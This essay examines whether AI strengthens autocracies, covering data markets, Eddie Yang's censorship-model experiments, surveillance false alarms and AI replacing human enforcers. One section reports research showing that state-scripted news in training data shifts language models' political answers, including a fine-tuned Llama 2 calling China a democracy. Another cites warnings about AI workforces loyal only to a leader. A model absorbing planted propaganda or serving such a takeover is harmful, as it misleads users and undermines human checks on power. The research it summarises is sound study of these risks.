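The thesis is more plausible for data that isn't on the internet. FAI, an American think tank, argues that the leading labs are using up the easily available public data, and that chips may be less scarce in the next five years than in the last five. If so, countries with special datasets would gain an advantage. The new chip rule makes it doubtful that chips will become less scarce for China, at least for now.

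Chinese officials began in 2015 to treat data as a "factor of production", like land and labor, according to DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*. China later became the first country to set up official data markets, and its companies can now list data as an asset on their balance sheets. A National Data Bureau, founded in 2023, coordinates the policy. On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed this effort to get economic value from data, which contrasts with Washington's focus on national security.

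A data advantage could probably matter most in robotics. A robot has to learn how objects move, slip and break, and web pages contain little information about this. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so it has many places to record machines and workers doing physical tasks. Lee himself now expects China to lead in robotics, though he does not cite data as a reason.

Most of this advantage would come from industrial scale. Companies can record the machines in their own factories under any form of government, and democracies such as Japan, Germany and South Korea also have large manufacturing industries. Autocracy might add something if the state forced rival companies to pool their records, or put robots into public spaces without seeking consent. But a data market is a way to get companies to share data voluntarily, and the Chinese government would have less need for one if it could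 simply take the data it wanted.

The advantage may not last, either. Hwang singled out robots that grasp objects as one of the best uses of simulation, because engineers understand the physics well enough to imitate it. Simulation is less reliable when engineers leave something out, such as wind when training a drone. But where it works, a country with fewer factories can replace much of the missing data with computation, which again favors countries that have the chips.

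## Does repression spoil the data that autocracies need?

Repression distorts data about opinions because people who fear punishment misrepresent their beliefs in public, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Data about physical processes, such as recordings of a robot arm, doesn't have this problem. Officials also introduce errors when their careers depend on the numbers they report. An autocracy may therefore collect far more data about its citizens than a democracy and still understand them less well, which is a problem for the governance claim in particular. The best evidence comes from censorship software, which becomes less accurate as repression increases. It is less clear that worse data weakens a regime.

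### The dictator's information problem

Repression can leave a ruler less secure because it hides discontent, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the dictator's dilemma. Secret police can break up a protest before it spreads, but their presence also makes people act loyal, so the ruler can't tell when to use them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) gives East Germany and Tunisia as examples of regimes that fell after hidden anger suddenly came into the open.

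Autocrats know that repression can spoil their data, and they try to get around the problem. Some run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a compromise in which the Chinese government leaves the internet open enough to monitor public complaints but stops people from using it to organize.

People still withhold a lot, however. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and found that 90.4% censored themselves at least to some degree. Their motives included avoiding deletion, account suspension and a police summons. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa (2026) ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and also found evidence that surveillance chills political speech.

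Hiding public opinion can also protect a ruler. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that heavy repression keeps the opposition, as well as the ruler, from knowing how popular the ruler is. Someone who would join a large protest may stay home if they have no idea how many others would come.

### Can cameras replace honest officials?

Farrell and two fellow political scientists, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, applied this old argument to AI in a September 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Replying to Harari, they argued that officials will manipulate any statistic that affects their careers, and that a model trained on manipulated statistics will reproduce the errors.

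They also thought AI could make errors grow. If police watch one neighborhood especially closely, they will record more offenses there, and a model trained on those records will direct police back to it. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose it, while in an autocracy few people are free to do so. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims rather than findings.

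Cameras and sensors might let a ruler bypass lying officials, because a local official can't easily play down a riot that national leaders are watching live. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the Communist Party's goal of "one-screen governance", in which leaders see events directly instead of waiting for reports from the bureaucracy. Two regional systems, one around Beijing and one around Shanghai, already let the authorities monitor more than 20% of China's population through a pair of screens.

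This works only where the systems connect. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of bureaucrats, and police software is often incompatible with other software in the same city. Officials can also tamper with the digital systems. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts how, during a 2022 banking crisis in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. The false codes would have made the bank run look like a health risk to anyone in Beijing who trusted them.

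Cameras also record events much better than opinions. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometers overnight to the old city of Kaifeng. For weeks, the authorities had cameras and drones to monitor the rides, but Weber reports that they were still shocked.

### Yang's censorship experiment

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested how repression affects software that finds political posts to censor. Such software learns from examples of sensitive and harmless posts. If people are too frightened to write sensitive posts, the software has few of them to learn from.

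Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts with a model from a Chinese social media company, then examined how accurately AI could censor under different levels of existing repression. Accuracy fell as censorship and repression increased, according to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025) adds that this happened especially during political crises.

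Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who has worked with Yang, explained the crisis result in Rory Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026). In a crisis, people suddenly write things they had been keeping to themselves. The software was trained on few such posts, so it misses them when the regime most wants them removed.

Adding more censored posts to the training data made almost no difference. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a bias that runs through all of it. Suppose 30% of citizens oppose a policy, but only a third of the opponents will admit it. A survey of ten thousand people will find about 10% opposition, and a survey of ten million will also find about 10%, with a smaller margin of error. This is a serious problem for Harari's argument, which relied on the quantity of centralized data.

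The experiment used a company's AI to measure sensitivity, so it may have missed any kinds of dissent that the AI already missed. It also tested only censorship, and the results don't apply to tasks such as face recognition, where fear doesn't make a person's data less useful.

### Can uncensored data from abroad repair the damage?

Yang did find one kind of data that helped: Twitter posts by Chinese-language users discussing similar subjects. Accounts of how much it helped seem to conflict. Farrell writes that accuracy improved significantly. In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites academic simulations as showing that foreign data does not offset the bias.

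Both accounts can be right. If, hypothetically, repression lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% and foreign posts raised it to 80%, the improvement would be large but half the loss would remain. Yang writes only that the free world "can help boost" AI's ability to censor, which is consistent with both accounts.

The repair will probably be partial, because people inside China often use puns, homophones and other coded language that Chinese speakers abroad don't need. To keep censors from collecting examples of this language, Law even advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly.

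Large language models may narrow the gap further, because many were trained on uncensored text. AiNews describes leaked instructions for a language model to flag content including historical analogies and idioms that people use for subtle political criticism. Censors can also react quickly to something new. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" spiked on Chinese platforms, and then the authorities suppressed them. Human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, so if the software becomes less accurate, censorship as a whole may lose less accuracy than the software does.

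The strength of China's language models suggests that the damage to Chinese AI is small outside politics. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex about an exception. She was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation, including ticket information, when it reached a mention of Mao Zedong. Pan said nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary tasks like this.

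### Why Yang and Roberts still see an authoritarian advantage

Yang and Roberts call the broader difficulty the "authoritarian data problem." Censorship and fear remove some views from the data AI learns from, and propaganda adds others. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that governments also pay for bots and human commentators whose posts are hard for developers to filter out because they imitate those of ordinary users.

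In an early demonstration, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The software represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it. The two versions associated quite different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Other programs built on these lists can reproduce the same differences.

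*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes data flowing in both directions between autocracies and democracies. Autocracies use data from open societies to improve AI for repression, as in the Twitter experiment. Developers in democracies train their models on text shaped by censorship and propaganda. The Journal of Democracy's summary of the essay concludes that "autocracies have the advantage" in this contest.

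This advantage is very different from the one Harari described, in which an autocracy gains from the data it extracts from its own people. Yang and Roberts argue that this data is poor, and that an autocracy gains by using other countries' data while keeping its own information under control. The advantage they describe therefore depends on other countries being open.

### How state media gets into Western models

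In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how propaganda enters models built in democracies. They began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

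Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them. State media is also often free to read, which makes it easier for AI developers to obtain than commercial newspapers.

To test whether scripted articles in a training set change a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

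This experiment shows cause and effect for one small model, but the researchers don't know how closely its training resembles that of commercial models, so they had to test those less directly. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. This shows that the language of the question affects the answer, but not that state control is the cause, since Chinese text might be friendlier to China for other reasons.

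The comparison between countries is correlational and covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the media were less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues argue that state media control is the best single explanation for all their results, but accept that each result has other possible explanations.

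They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, and Fortune (2026) also notes that the evidence does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models. Favorable answers may help China's reputation, but they don't improve its AI industry or give its leaders better information. They could even mislead Chinese officials who ask such a model about conditions in China.

### The false alarm problem

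Even with honest data, a government would struggle to find a few opponents in a large population. A system that scores people for risk flags those who score above a threshold. If the government lowers the threshold, it will flag more innocent people, and if it raises it, it will miss more real opponents. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this the calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

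In their example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about threats and innocent people alike:

- Real threats flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Innocent people flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a real threat. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. But such accuracy would be hard to reach and harder to keep, because people learn what the system looks for and change their slang or leave their phones at home, while local officials hide or exaggerate threats to suit their superiors.

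A regime may also be able to tolerate the false alarms. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have reason to accept many of them, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing a single threat. She expects a backlash only if surveillance harms a large share of the population. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so strengthen the system.

The police also don't have to arrest everyone the system flags. In the example, the system cuts the search from a million people to about 10,000 and misses almost none of the real threats. A second check that was also 99% accurate, and whose errors were independent of the first's, would leave about 100 innocent people flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for sorting leads for human review and for identifying people already on file, but they object to relying on it to pick out unknown opponents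 from the whole population.

Finally, surveillance can work through fear even if its predictions are poor. People who believe that an algorithm tracks everything they do may censor themselves, an effect Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "dictator's dividend". But this also increases preference falsification, which leaves the ruler less informed. The fear may also fade once people see the system fail.

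Their main example of failure is China's zero-covid policy, which ended soon after protests in November 2022. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, although wrongly assigned health codes caused anger, the protesters were mainly objecting to lockdowns, which confined people whether or not an algorithm had flagged them.

### Would better AI replace the enforcers?

Even after a regime identifies its opponents, somebody must arrest them. Lian, in the *Journal of Democracy* (October 2026), calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem", because the ruler's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's regime, for example, still relied heavily on such people in January 2026. Its cameras did not prevent huge protests, and it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

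In an essay quoted by Truex, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people will go only so far in their cruelty. He expects more capable AI to remove this limit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) similarly warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could obtain an AI workforce loyal only to them.

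AI could also weaken human resistance before it replaces anyone. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators often govern badly because they choose loyal subordinates over competent ones, who are more dangerous to them. He and Bruce Schneier argue that AI might ease the problem by monitoring subordinates more closely or by doing their jobs, though the title suggests he doubts it will go smoothly. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa worries that AI surveillance could expose officials who slow down, leak or refuse improper orders.

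In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about what AI has achieved so far. They stress that China's control still relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police, and report that recorded dissent has continued to rise. They acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without surveillance, and Beraja and colleagues' findings on AI purchases suggest the same, so the rise doesn't show that surveillance has failed. They see a greater danger in countries that are becoming autocratic, which can now buy parts of a surveillance system that China took decades to build.

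These views conflict less than they seem to, because Carrozza and colleagues describe present-day China, while Amodei describes what more powerful AI could do. China has started to move in the direction he fears. In March 2025, police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid patrol robot, but according to Weber, such robots may only identify suspicious behavior, not make arrests. Pan points out another obstacle for most autocracies, which is that the owners of the Chinese or American models they rely on could cut off their access.

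If machines did take over enforcement, the data problem would matter less to a ruler's survival, because a ruler who can put down any uprising has less need to know that one is coming. The ruler would still lack honest information about whether policies were working, so the regime could be both secure and badly governed.
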